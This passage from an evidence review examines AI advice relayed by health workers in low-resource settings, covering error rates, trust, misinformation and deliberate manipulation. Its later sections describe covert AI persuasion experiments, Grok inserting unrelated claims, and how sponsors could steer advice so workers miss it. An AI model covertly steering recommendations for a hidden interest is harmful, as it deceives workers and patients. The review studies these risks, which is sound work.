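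Doctors' ratings of single answers give lower rates. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), doctors licensed in the United States rated 888 chatbot answers, nearly all from late 2024, and considered between 5% and 13% unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Reviewers in Nairobi considered a similar share of replies harmful (7.8%), but the questions and definitions differed, so these studies cannot show whether an AI gives harmful advice more often to patients or to health workers.

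### How the AI compares with local doctors

LLMs have given better written advice than local doctors when a health worker described the case. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, 101 Rwandan community health workers recorded 5,609 usable questions about typical patients. General practitioners, senior nurses and five LLMs answered them. Senior doctors then scored a random sample of 524 questions and their answers on 11 measures, including the likelihood and severity of harm, and kept the 506 they could agree on.

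The two best models averaged about 4.5 out of 5. One of them, Gemini-2, beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. The four models that could answer in Kinyarwanda scored 0.15 points lower in that language than in English, but still higher than the clinicians. Models might score lower in a live service, because linguists had corrected the software's transcripts of the workers' recordings before the models received them. Nurses had also rejected 1,534 of the original 7,143 questions, some because they lacked the information needed for a sound answer.

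*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap in Kenya. It compared five LLMs with 51 doctors on 507 cases written by nurses. More than half of the doctors had been practising for less than a year. Experienced family physicians rated the answers without being told who or what had written them.

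| Average rating out of 5 (higher is better) | Doctors | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| No critical information left out | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| No unnecessary information | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

The doctors and the LLMs had slightly different tasks. The doctors wrote by hand, as if advising a nurse who already knew the basics, and their typical answer was 100 words long. The LLMs were prompted to act as a professor of primary healthcare, and their typical answers ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. Some of what the doctors left out may therefore have been things a nurse did not need to be told. The length and style of the answers may also have revealed which came from an AI.

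Neither study tested community health workers or clinical officers, who would usually check the AI's advice. They have less training than the doctors in these studies, so they would probably do worse on written cases. With a real patient, however, they can observe, listen and ask follow-up questions.

The models' high scores also depended on health workers. In both studies, a trained person had decided what to mention and how to word it. When members of the public in the UK had to do this themselves, they benefited little from the LLMs' knowledge. The studies used different models, tasks and scoring, so this contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the failures in the scripted conversations.

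### The cost of overriding good advice

If the AI is usually better than the person checking it, overriding it can harm patients as well as protect them. Suppose a worker follows 78% of helpful recommendations and 60% of harmful ones, the rates at which Nairobi's clinicians at least partly followed safe and unsafe red alerts. The table shows how many helpful and harmful recommendations the worker would stop out of 1,000, at two assumed error rates for the AI.

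| | 8% of advice harmful | 2% of advice harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful recommendations stopped | 32 | 8 |
| Helpful recommendations rejected | 202 | 216 |
| Helpful ones rejected for each harmful one stopped | 6 | 27 |

With the higher error rate, the worker's overrides do more good than harm only if stopping one harmful recommendation matters more than losing about six helpful ones. That could easily be true if the harmful advice is a fatal dose and the helpful advice is a routine test. With the lower error rate, the same worker rejects 27 helpful recommendations for each harmful one stopped. So as the AI improves, the worker's overrides will do more harm relative to the good unless the worker becomes more selective.

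The table makes overriding look worse than it is, because some rejected advice would have made no difference. Patients without a health worker may also ignore or misunderstand good advice, as many of the British participants seem to have done. The good advice that workers reject therefore has to be weighed against the good advice that patients would fail to follow on their own, and nobody has measured both in the same place.

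### Trials with and without human help

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes the closest trial, which took place in two hospitals in western China. Researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use a chatbot called PreA alone, to use it with a medical assistant's help, or to go without it. PreA asked patients about their illness and wrote a report for the specialist, with possible diagnoses and tests.

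The assistant made no detectable difference. Patients in both PreA groups spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, and experts rated the resulting reports similarly. Specialist consultations lasted just over three minutes in both groups, compared with 4.4 minutes for patients without PreA.

This result weakens the case for employing someone just to help patients describe their symptoms, at least when the chatbot asks its questions before giving advice and the patients can use a mobile phone. It does not show that patients can safely do without a health worker, because the assistant mainly offered technical help, every patient then saw a specialist, and safety was not among the trial's main outcomes.

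Teaching patients how to use a chatbot may also reduce the need for a helper. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, ran a trial with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces, most of them in rural areas. Half had access to video lessons of up to 30 seconds each before using the chatbot. This group showed more awareness of their health needs in their chatbot conversations, scoring 2.95 on average compared with 2.34 for the others, though the lessons helped rural participants less than urban ones. The trial had no usual-care group, partly because primary care doctors were so scarce, so it cannot show whether the chatbot was better than existing care.

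Patients can also consult a chatbot first and then see a clinician, so that each checks the other. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this across more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital by randomly offering patients a chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot usually added warnings when it mentioned antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests freely. Among patients offered it, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%.

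The changes occurred mainly among doctors who said they were open to patients' views, which suggests that patients had raised the chatbot's advice with them. This could protect patients from a clinician or drug seller who prescribes too much, but it could also leave them without a drug they need. Chen and colleagues found no sign of worse health in the short term. In surveys, however, patients who had been offered the chatbot were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice.

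A direct comparison could randomly assign villages to usual care, a chatbot for patients, or health workers using the same AI. Researchers would need to follow everyone who fell ill, including people who never used the AI, because chatbots and health workers may reach different people. In the Chinese hospital, only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it, and they were more likely than the rest to be young, male and employed. A study that followed only chatbot users could make direct use look safe while leaving out people the chatbot failed to reach.

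## When do trusted health workers correct false health claims, and when do they spread them?

Health workers can correct a false claim if they know the truth and address the household's worries. They spread false claims when they have the facts wrong, and sometimes when they know the facts but want to reassure someone. Trust makes people more likely to believe the worker, whether or not the claim is true.

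Suppose a health worker makes 100 statements, 90 true and 10 false. If households believe half of what she says, they end up with 45 true beliefs and 5 false ones. If they trust her enough to believe 80%, they end up with 72 true beliefs and 8 false ones. The extra trust adds nine true beliefs for every false one, so it is well worth having. But if half of what she says about a new vaccine is false, more trust adds as many false beliefs as true ones.

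### Trials of trusted messengers

The clearest evidence that trust in doctors can change behaviour comes from the Czech Republic. *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) starts from a survey of 9,650 doctors, 89% of whom trusted the approved vaccines. When the researchers asked 2,101 members of the public to guess that figure, the most common answer was 50%. In March 2021, they showed a randomly chosen half of these people the doctors' real answers.

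From July to November, when any adult could get a vaccine, the vaccination rate was about 4 percentage points higher in the informed group than in the other group, where it was 70 to 75%. The informed group therefore had 13 to 16% fewer unvaccinated people. Participants reported their own vaccinations, but a survey by another company contradicted only two of these reports.

No doctor spoke to the participants, so the trial tested trust in the profession rather than in a particular doctor. The result may also be unusual, because Wadhwa and colleagues cite an analysis of 89 randomised trials in which messages about what other people do or approve of had little effect on average. Doctors' opinions may be more persuasive than other people's, or the Czech message may have worked because so many people had underestimated doctors' support.

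Corrections from other trusted sources have had mixed results. In *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020) worked with a trusted civil society organisation in Zimbabwe to send corrections of COVID-19 rumours to 27,000 subscribers at randomly varied times. Among the 864 people surveyed, the messages raised knowledge by a modest 0.26 standard deviations and appeared to reduce lockdown violations by 30 percentage points. The researchers measured violations by asking people how many items on a list applied to them, which protects privacy but tends to give imprecise estimates.

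By contrast, *Busting contraception myths and misconceptions among youth in Kwale County, Kenya* reports a trial that randomly assigned 740 young people to groups, one of which could request information by text message. The number of myths believed fell by 11.1% in that group and by 11.3% in the group that received standard care, so the fall alone was not evidence that the texts worked.

*Interventions to increase vaccination in vulnerable groups*, an overview of reviews, found moderately certain evidence that home visits by lay health workers increase childhood vaccination in poor families. But the workers may also remind parents of a vaccination date or tell them where to go, so a higher vaccination rate does not prove that the workers corrected false beliefs.

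In Sierra Leone, bringing vaccines closer seems to have mattered more than private persuasion. *Last-mile delivery increases vaccine uptake in Sierra Leone* reports that adult vaccination rose by about 29 percentage points in villages that received a temporary vaccination clinic and door-to-door visits, and by 23 points in those that received a clinic and small-group activities. In 50 of the door-to-door villages, researchers randomly chose which buildings to visit. People who had a private or semi-private conversation about the vaccine were no more likely to get it than other residents. Those who had the conversation may have told their neighbours what they learned, which would hide some of the benefit.

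A trial in Haiti, Malawi and Rwanda should give more direct evidence on whether community health workers can correct rumours. SSRC's *Leveraging community health workers to combat health misinformation* describes how workers report false claims by phone and receive scripts to use in their communities. Researchers randomly assign areas to 12 months of messages about either COVID-19 or mental health, then track attitudes and the use of services. The main results do not appear to be out yet, but the first surveys show that trusted workers can have doubts of their own.

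### Trusted workers with doubts of their own

Armbruster, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring community engagement and trust in community health workers*, surveyed 1,920 people in the trial areas. Among people who had met their health worker in the past six months, those who had spent more time with the worker trusted them more. Contact may build trust, but people who already trust a worker may also seek them out. Workers have little chance to correct rumours among people they don't meet, and about a third of respondents had not met their worker in those six months (51% in Haiti, 47% in Rwanda and 6% in Malawi).

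Malawi had the most contact and, by a small margin, the highest trust. But *Community health workers' knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of risk for COVID-19* (Dubique, Armbruster and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 175 workers in each country and found that 58 in Malawi had not had a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with five in Haiti and none in Rwanda. The unvaccinated Malawian workers most often cited fears that the vaccine was harmful or had side effects. They may still have recommended it, but a neighbour who asked would have been discouraged to learn that they had not taken it themselves.

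More training does not reliably prevent false beliefs. In spring 2021, Oyeyemi, Fagbemi and colleagues surveyed 557 health workers in Ondo State, Nigeria (*Belief in COVID-19 Conspiracy Theories, Level of Trust in Government Information*, 2023). The table shows the results for the three largest professions.

| | Doctors | Nurses | Community health extension workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reject the claim that the vaccine contains microchips | 8 of 68 (12%) | 40 of 120 (33%) | 55 of 226 (24%) |
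| Did not reject the claim that the vaccine alters DNA | 21 of 67 (31%) | 55 of 120 (46%) | 43 of 223 (19%) |
| Would take the vaccine | 50 of 69 (72%) | 59 of 118 (50%) | 205 of 227 (90%) |

Extension workers have less training than doctors or nurses, but they were the least likely to accept the DNA claim and the most willing to take the vaccine. The figures overstate outright belief because Oyeyemi and colleagues counted "neutral" answers along with agreement. The respondents were also volunteers recruited through WhatsApp, so they may not represent the state's health workers.

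Health workers hear many of the same rumours as their patients. *Misinformation, knowledge and COVID-19 vaccine acceptance* surveyed 311 health workers and 253 members of the public in Kampala in 2022. About 90% of respondents had come across rumours about the vaccine's side effects. Even so, 77% of the health workers were vaccinated, compared with 64% of the public.

Professional messaging groups can spread these rumours quickly. In Ondo, every health profession had WhatsApp groups, and 45% of the workers surveyed named social media among their main trusted sources on COVID-19. Kopilaš and Gajović (2020), in *Wildfire-Like Effect of a WhatsApp Campaign*, studied a group of 205 people, 68% of them medical professionals, that campaigned for four days against supposed health effects of 5G mobile networks. The case shows that a campaign based on a doubtful health claim can reach many medical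 staff within days. It does not show how common such beliefs are among them, because the organiser had invited personal contacts.

### Believing a claim and repeating it

A health worker who tells a researcher that a vaccine is dangerous may not say so to patients. For example, *COVID-19 vaccine acceptance and hesitancy in N’Djamena, Chad* quotes a health worker who claimed that the COVID-19 vaccine infects people with HIV and kills them within two years. This is evidence that she believed the claim, but it doesn't show whether she repeated it to patients.

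Many health workers recommend vaccines despite their doubts. *Impact of perceived factors of coronavirus infection on COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Gelyi, Azaare and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 260 health workers in Ghana. Only 156 agreed that the COVID-19 vaccine was safe, but 222 said they would recommend it to eligible people. So at least 66 of them, a quarter of the sample, would recommend a vaccine they did not agree was safe. *Barriers and enhancers to COVID-19 vaccination among healthcare workers in Zimbabwe* found that 86.5% of health workers recommended the vaccine, although concerns about its safety and effectiveness were common.

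When health workers pass on official advice that they privately doubt, this habit protects patients if the advice is right. The habit is less reassuring when the advice comes from an AI, because workers may also pass on a wrong recommendation despite their doubts.

A health worker's doubts can still affect what patients hear, for example if the worker leaves out a recommendation. For *Understanding vaccine recommendation behaviours among healthcare workers in Senegal*, Cortaredona, Verger and colleagues (2025) interviewed 302 health workers, including 72 community workers and local women who act as mediators. About 80% said they had always recommended the COVID-19 vaccine to unvaccinated adults in 2021 and 2022, and 90% said they always recommended the measles, rubella and yellow fever vaccines for infants who had missed them. Workers who were less committed to vaccination, or less confident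 about discussing it with hesitant patients, recommended vaccines less consistently. The workers reported their own behaviour, so the true rates may be lower.

Studies of contraceptive advice provide more direct evidence that health workers pass on false claims. In Uganda, actors posed as young clients for *Young peoples’ interface with providers of contraceptive care*. One provider told a student to take the contraceptive pill an hour before sex instead of daily, which would leave her unprotected. *An in-depth interview study of women’s perspectives* examines what 83 women in Ethiopia and Kenya believed about contraception and later fertility. It found that health-care providers were an important source of both accurate and inaccurate information. In *Quality of family planning services in Mexico*, a woman recalled a clinic's health promoter saying that contraceptive pills "poison the body"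 if taken for a long time. These accounts don't show how often false claims reach patients.

A worker can also give false information when she knows the correct answer. In a study by Sehgal and colleagues, an actor posing as a woman seeking family-planning advice spoke by phone to 20 ASHAs in Rajasthan, who did not know they were being studied. In one call, the woman said she had a nine-month-old baby and asked twice whether another pregnancy so soon could be harmful. The ASHA said no both times. In an interview shortly afterwards, the same ASHA correctly explained the risks of closely spaced pregnancies.

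The ASHA may have wanted to reassure the caller, or the unexpected call may have flustered her. Either way, a knowledge test would not have detected the problem, and an AI that gave her the correct fact would have told her something she already knew.

### What it takes to change a household's mind

The ASHAs in Rajasthan usually repeated their explanation when people resisted, and some recalled being trained to do this. One described visiting a household four or five times without success and said, "We are tired of explaining". On those visits, she told the family that contraceptive pills could damage the uterus and urged sterilisation instead. The claim about the pills is false, so by persisting she repeated misinformation. ASHAs also receive a payment for each sterilisation client, although the interview contains no evidence that this influenced her.

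Repeating accurate information can also fail, because a family may have reasons for refusing other than a false belief. In one call, a woman had four daughters, and her husband and mother-in-law wanted a son to support the family in old age. She accepted that another pregnancy would be risky, but the ASHA kept repeating the risk and saying that girls are as good as boys, without addressing who would support the parents.

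Sehgal and colleagues describe a similar gap in a study of 146 ASHAs in Bihar. The ASHAs often recognised that family pressure or community beliefs led people to reject advice, but when asked how they would respond, they mostly proposed explaining the health benefits.

An ASHA may also have to persuade someone other than the person she is advising. "If the husband agrees, then the whole family becomes easy to work with," one told the researchers. Another described bringing a woman, her husband and her mother-in-law together, then staying in touch with the woman by phone so she could speak privately. A third offered to make flatbread for a woman who was worried about housework while recovering from sterilisation. This kind of help is hard to provide in a phone call, and in 15 of the 20 test calls the woman was left to raise the matter at home herself.

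Sehgal and colleagues argue that a woman who understands her options and declines contraception has been counselled well, even though the ASHA did not persuade her. Correcting a false claim about side effects can help her decide, but using a true one to pressure her does not.

An AI could help health workers respond to rumours they have not heard before. *Community Health Volunteers' experiences of implementing COVID-19 vaccine education and promotion* describes people in Kenya who wanted the Moderna vaccine because they had heard that AstraZeneca's caused death and Johnson & Johnson's caused insomnia. A volunteer could ask a chatbot about each claim before visiting a worried family.

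A chatbot does not give a community health worker time for more visits, and she may not have time to use it. In a group of 20 ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists) in Rajasthan, 19 knew about ASHA Saheli, an LLM chatbot on WhatsApp that answers their clinical questions, but none had used it in the previous month. When asked about the chatbot, one described her heavy workload, and another said she could not afford to use WhatsApp to give people information.

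### When the claim comes from an AI

The ASHA in the earlier example, who believed a chatbot's false claim about a missed measles-rubella vaccine, might tell a mother that it was too late for the vaccine. The mother would not see any on-screen warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. If she hesitated, the ASHA might return and repeat the claim.

The mother might then ask a nurse, who could get the same wrong answer from the same chatbot. The mother would reasonably think that two professionals agreed, although neither had checked the claim independently. The Czech trial suggests that agreement among medical professionals persuades people, but it tested accurate information about their views, so applying its findings to a shared AI error is an inference.

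Some workers want patients to know that an AI agrees with them. Wadhwa and colleagues cite earlier research in which community health workers valued an AI's output, even when its explanations were hard to follow, because it gave their advice legitimacy with patients. In Rajasthan, some ASHAs wanted to play a training chatbot's audio to families, and one said the recording "will make them listen, make them understand".

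An ASHA who struggles to persuade a mother-in-law has good reason to want a second authority to back her up. That helps if both she and the AI are right. But she is more likely to play a recording that supports her than one that contradicts her. The ASHA who believed that the pill damages the uterus, for example, would have little reason to play an answer saying that it does not. If she rephrased the question and got an answer that supported her, the family would hear only that one.

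Mentioning the AI could also make people trust the advice less. Wadhwa and colleagues cite an experiment in which descriptions of an AI dermatologist's ability and integrity changed how much people trusted it, although its information stayed the same. They also cite research showing that people's willingness to share health information with a remote monitoring system depended on whether a doctor or an AI gave the advice. These findings suggest that the source matters, but they do not show how a family would react to a familiar health worker who says an AI helped her.

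The women in Lagos who found ChatGPT-aided answers more trustworthy did not know which answers ChatGPT had helped to write, so their ratings do not show how disclosing its use would affect trust. If disclosure lowered trust in right and wrong advice equally, it would prevent some false beliefs but also some true ones.

The table separates what researchers have measured with health workers and AI together from what other evidence only suggests.

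| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A worker accepts a false AI claim | Measured in experiments with ASHAs, who said whether they would follow the advice |
| A worker acts on harmful AI advice | Measured in Nairobi from clinicians' notes, which do not record what they told patients |
| A worker repeats a false AI claim to a family | Inferred from false contraceptive advice that providers gave without AI |
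| The family believes the claim more because the worker said it | Inferred from research on trust in doctors and health workers |
| The family acts on the claim | Inferred from trials that tested accurate information |
| Mentioning the AI gives the worker's advice more authority | Suggested by workers' own accounts, not by measurements of families' beliefs |

Researchers could investigate these gaps by following errors that occur naturally, since it would be unethical to send workers into homes with false medical claims. When an expert on the Nigerian telephone hotline calls a worker about unsafe advice, a researcher could ask the family, with their consent, what the worker told them, whether they believed it and whether they acted on it. The researcher could then make sure the family received the correct advice.

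## Does a human intermediary protect patients from deliberate manipulation?

A health worker can protect patients from an AI that tries to persuade them, because the patients never have the long private conversations in which chatbots persuade best. The worker offers much less protection when someone has manipulated the advice the worker receives. In the United States, a health records company took money from an opioid maker to show doctors alerts about pain treatment, and the alerts ran for almost three years. In Brazil, a government web form recommended unproven COVID-19 drugs to clinicians, and outsiders exposed it within about two weeks.

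### How steering differs from error

Accidental errors vary, and some are odd enough for anyone to catch, like the Nairobi record in which the model misread a clinician's shorthand as female genital circumcision. Someone who manipulates an AI can choose an error within the range of normal practice, repeat it for every suitable patient and aim it at decisions that the health worker can't easily check.

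Suppose a drug company manipulates an AI to sell more of an expensive antibiotic. Health workers would soon notice if the AI recommended the drug for a broken arm, but they would be much less likely to notice if it recommended the drug for children with pneumonia who would do just as well on a cheaper one. The diagnosis would be right and the children would recover, but their families would have spent money they needed for something else.

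In the Nairobi trial, clinicians rejected plainly unsafe red alerts more often than somewhat unsafe ones, though the numbers were small. A company that wanted clinicians to follow its advice would avoid anything plainly unsafe, so workers may stop less steered advice than their rejection of accidental errors suggests. However, steered advice repeats, so a worker who recognises it once can watch for it, but after 50 similar recommendations she may take it for normal practice.

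### Who could steer the advice?

The table lists some possibilities. They are inferences about motives, not findings.

| Who steers | Possible aim | Why the worker might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug company | To sell more of its product | The product is a real treatment for the condition |
| Platform that sells placement | To earn money from companies that want recommendations | Paid and unpaid advice look the same |
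| Government | To support an official policy or cut spending | The advice agrees with what her supervisors tell her |
| Intruder or rogue employee | Money, disruption or a political cause | The tool has been reliable until now |

Changing an LLM's instructions may be enough to steer what it tells people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, note that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. In their experiment, they instructed two commercial models to argue covertly for or against an economic policy, and the models did so in thousands of ordinary conversations. They also mention a growing concern that political actors could influence the sources a chatbot draws on, which would not require access to the chatbot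 itself.

Those examples were political, so they do not show how readily a model would give dangerous medical advice if told to. But an AI can make false claims without being told to lie. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, told several models to persuade people to support a policy by giving them information, and some of the models were far less accurate than the human persuaders in the study. A company may also be able to sell a drug without making false claims.

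### The opioid maker's alert

Practice Fusion gave American doctors free software for patient records and earned money partly from drug companies, which paid it to create alerts. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion admitted was true, describes its deal with an unnamed opioid maker. For almost $1 million, Practice Fusion built an alert about pain that both companies expected to increase sales of extended-release opioids, which are long-acting and highly addictive painkillers. When Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, later pleaded guilty to federal charges, the department named it as a company that had paid Practice Fusion to promote its opioids.

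The alert had three stages. The first reminded the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale of zero to ten. The second suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain if the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third suggested a treatment plan and offered an alphabetical menu of options, which included opioids, extended-release ones among them, as well as treatments such as physical therapy, surgery and non-opioid painkillers.

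A doctor could choose any of these options, and nothing on the menu was false. But two weeks after the contract took effect, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published guidelines recommending that doctors prefer other treatments to opioids for chronic pain and, if they did start a patient on opioids, begin with the short-acting kind. Staff at both companies read the guidelines and left these recommendations out of the alert. According to the US Department of Justice's criminal charges (*Information*, 2020), a doctor at the drug company had listed as one concern that the programme "can't look as if we are directing information or therapy".

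The alert went live in July 2016. By the end of November it had appeared in 21 million patient visits and reached 97,000 health-care providers. By the time it ended in spring 2019, it had appeared about 230 million times. Practice Fusion admitted that providers who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. Prosecutors put the increase at tens of thousands of prescriptions, though this comparison between providers could exaggerate the alert's effect if doctors with more patients in pain were more likely to receive it.

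Even 100,000 extra prescriptions would be fewer than one for every 2,000 alerts. This ratio doesn't measure how often users followed the alerts' advice, because many alerts only prompted them for a pain score. Still, it shows how a tool with enough users can do a great deal of harm even if it rarely changes what each user does.

The two companies also presented results showing that the share of treatment plans that included opioids had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. This looked reassuring, but doctors who received the alert were completing thousands more plans each month than those who did not, and prosecutors say the presentation left out what doctors had actually prescribed. STAT (2020) reported that the alert led to more than 700,000 plans between 2016 and 2017, and that over 140,000 patients received opioids after an alert. Some of those patients would probably have received them anyway.

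In April 2014, a colleague warned a Practice Fusion salesperson that letting a sponsor influence clinical decisions had legal implications. In December 2016, a lawyer for the drug company considered pausing the programme, but it continued. The public learned of the scheme only in January 2020, when Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil cases. Vermont's chief federal prosecutor said investigators in her office had discovered it but did not say how, according to the Associated Press' *US attorney announces $145M settlement in opioid case*, so it is unclear whether any of the doctors who received the alert raised concerns.

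Jamie Weisman, a dermatologist near Atlanta who had used the software for five years, learned of the deal from the news. She told the Los Angeles Times (*In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors*, 2020) that she did not recall seeing such an alert. Doctors who did see one could not tell from the screen who had paid for it. The civil case alleged 13 more sponsored arrangements. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, drug companies allegedly chose the guidelines behind the alerts, decided which patients would trigger them and sometimes wrote the text.

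These doctors had far more training than most intermediaries in poorer health systems. If they could not see that a drug company had shaped the menu, a community health worker is unlikely to notice similar manipulation in an LLM's advice.

### Seven drugs for any two symptoms

In January 2021, Brazil's health minister, Eduardo Pazuello, launched TrateCov during a visit to Manaus, a city in the Amazon where COVID-19 patients were running out of oxygen. TrateCov was a web form that suggested whether a patient had COVID-19 and what to prescribe, based on the symptoms and risk factors a clinician entered.

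Brazil's federal audit court, the Tribunal de Contas da União, examined the form at the request of a Senate inquiry. Its *Relatório de Inspeção* (2021) found that any two symptoms were enough for a "probable" diagnosis of COVID-19, even a headache and nausea, or pain in the upper and lower back. Baldness counted as a risk factor. If the user chose to begin "early treatment", the form always listed the same seven drugs, including chloroquine, hydroxychloroquine, ivermectin and two antibiotics. For four of them, it gave every patient the same dose. None of the seven had proven value as an early treatment for COVID-19.

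The ministry may have believed the drugs worked, in which case this was a sincere mistake rather than steering in the strict sense. But the government was promoting the drugs, and the form recommended them whatever the patient's illness. The Brazilian Report (2021) described the form as typical of how Jair Bolsonaro's government handled the pandemic.

When asked about the form, the ministry replied that it gave doctors full autonomy to choose the best treatment for each patient, according to the Brazilian news site Congresso em Foco (2021). The ministry was thus presenting the doctor as the safeguard. The Federal Council of Medicine, which regulates Brazil's doctors, disagreed. On 21 January it asked the ministry to remove the form immediately, objecting that the form gave scientific validation to drugs without international recognition, interfered with doctors' autonomy and encouraged self-medication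 (Congresso em Foco, 2021).

The ministry took TrateCov offline and said that someone had broken into a pilot version and activated it. But the ministry had advertised the form on its own website (Crusoé, *Saúde tira do ar TrateCov e diz que plataforma foi ativada 'indevidamente'*), and the auditors found no sign of tampering with its code. The ministry later told the Senate that the form was a prototype for doctors and had never been released to the public (Senado Federal, *Ofício nº 2085/2021*, 2021), but anyone with the link could use it from at least 7 to 22 January. It is unclear how many clinicians used it or how many patients received the drugs as a result.

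TrateCov was much easier to expose than Practice Fusion's alert. Any journalist or programmer could enter a headache and nausea and see chloroquine on the screen, and Congresso em Foco published a test in which the form produced a prescription. Practice Fusion's alert appeared inside doctors' private records and recommended only what a doctor might have chosen anyway. Neither tool was an LLM. An LLM could give plausible advice like Practice Fusion's while varying the wording for each patient, so two workers who compared their screens might not recognise the same recommendation.

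### What the worker keeps away from the patient

When health workers use the AI on patients' behalf, patients don't talk with it themselves, and AI can be very persuasive in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models and people try to change participants' views on British policies by text. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations, and those about policies typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared in advance.

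The AI seems to have won by giving people more information. It wrote almost 300 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A health worker who explains a treatment aloud similarly limits how much the patient hears.

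Even with the limit, the AI kept about 70% of its persuasive effect. Participants were also poor at detecting false claims. Whether they felt that the other side had made things up depended very little on how much of the information was inaccurate. They were members of the public discussing politics, so a trained health worker might do better with medical claims, at least on subjects she knows. Hackenburg and colleagues add that messages can be unusually effective within existing relationships, such as those between doctors and patients. A familiar health worker who speaks for the AI could therefore restore some of the persuasive effect lost in the shorter conversation.

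The intermediary may also keep personal details, such as a patient's fears or family quarrels, from a manipulator, but it is uncertain how much this helps. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results. Messages tailored to people's psychology were much more persuasive in one study, but personal details made little difference in another. Steering a prescription takes clinical information instead. Practice Fusion's alert used pain scores and diagnoses to choose its patients, and a health worker has to give an AI the same sort of facts to get useful advice.

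### Can a tool persuade the worker?

The worker does have conversations with the AI, perhaps several a day for years. To test whether slow, hidden persuasion works, Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, the chatbot began covertly arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved another group by 21 points.

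The covert version failed partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the argument. When it did raise the subject, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

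This is reassuring about attempts to change a health worker's general opinions, for example by slipping doubts about vaccines into advice on other subjects, but less so about clinical advice. Workers will ask about coughs, so a chatbot that favours one cough medicine will have direct opportunities to recommend it. In a smaller test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it more positively to some than to others. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight weeks of covert persuasion.

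The covert arguments also had a larger effect among people who had a conversation suited to such arguments in the 24 hours before the survey. This comparison was not planned, and these people may have differed from the others. Even if the effect fades quickly, that would give little protection in a clinic, where the worker decides within minutes of reading the advice. She may also follow the advice without changing her mind about anything. The doctors who chose an opioid from Practice Fusion's menu did not have to change their opinion of opioids.

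### How one worker carries the advice to many households

A manipulator has to influence each patient who uses a chatbot directly. A health worker can pass manipulated advice on to hundreds of people, and those who trust her are more likely to act on it. Under the harm formula given earlier, a worker who reduces accidental harm can therefore increase deliberate harm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, 100 workers use the same AI and each advises 500 patients a year. The AI gives harmful advice for 2,000 of these 50,000 patients, or 4%. As before, patients act on 40% of what a chatbot tells them and 80% of what a health worker tells them. The workers follow 40% of the harmful advice when it is accidental but 75% when someone has designed it to look normal.

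| | Harmful recommendations | Share workers follow | Patients who act on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | 2,000 | No worker | 800 |
| Workers, accidental errors | 2,000 | 40% | 640 |
| Workers, steered advice | 2,000 | 75% | 1,200 |

Compared with direct use, the workers reduce the harm from accidental errors by a fifth but increase the harm from deliberate steering by half. The second figure assumes that a manipulative chatbot would be no more persuasive to patients than an ordinary one. If it could persuade 60% of them to act, steering would do as much harm through direct use as through the workers.

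The worker may also pass on the advice without saying that it came from an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so knowing the source might not make patients more sceptical. But it would tell them what to complain about. A patient who suspects that a medicine was unnecessary can blame the worker or the shop, but has no reason to report software they don't know was used.

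Workers who share an AI tool can also make the same mistake at the same time. When workers err independently, one might overuse antibiotics while another forgets to measure blood pressure, and either could correct the other. If both follow the same manipulated recommendation, neither will correct the other, and a patient who switches to another clinic that uses the same AI may encounter the same error there.

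### When would the pattern show?

The uniformity that makes steering harmful also makes it detectable, but usually only to someone who can see many workers' decisions. Suppose the steered advice in the example is to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic, and the workers would otherwise prescribe antibiotics to 10% of their patients. The table shows an average month. The normal range covers about 95% of months if the numbers vary only by chance.

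| Antibiotic prescriptions in one month | One worker | All 100 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected without steering | 4 | 417 |
| Normal range | 0 to 8 | 378 to 455 |
| Extra because of steering | 1 | 125 |
| Expected with steering | 5 | 542 |

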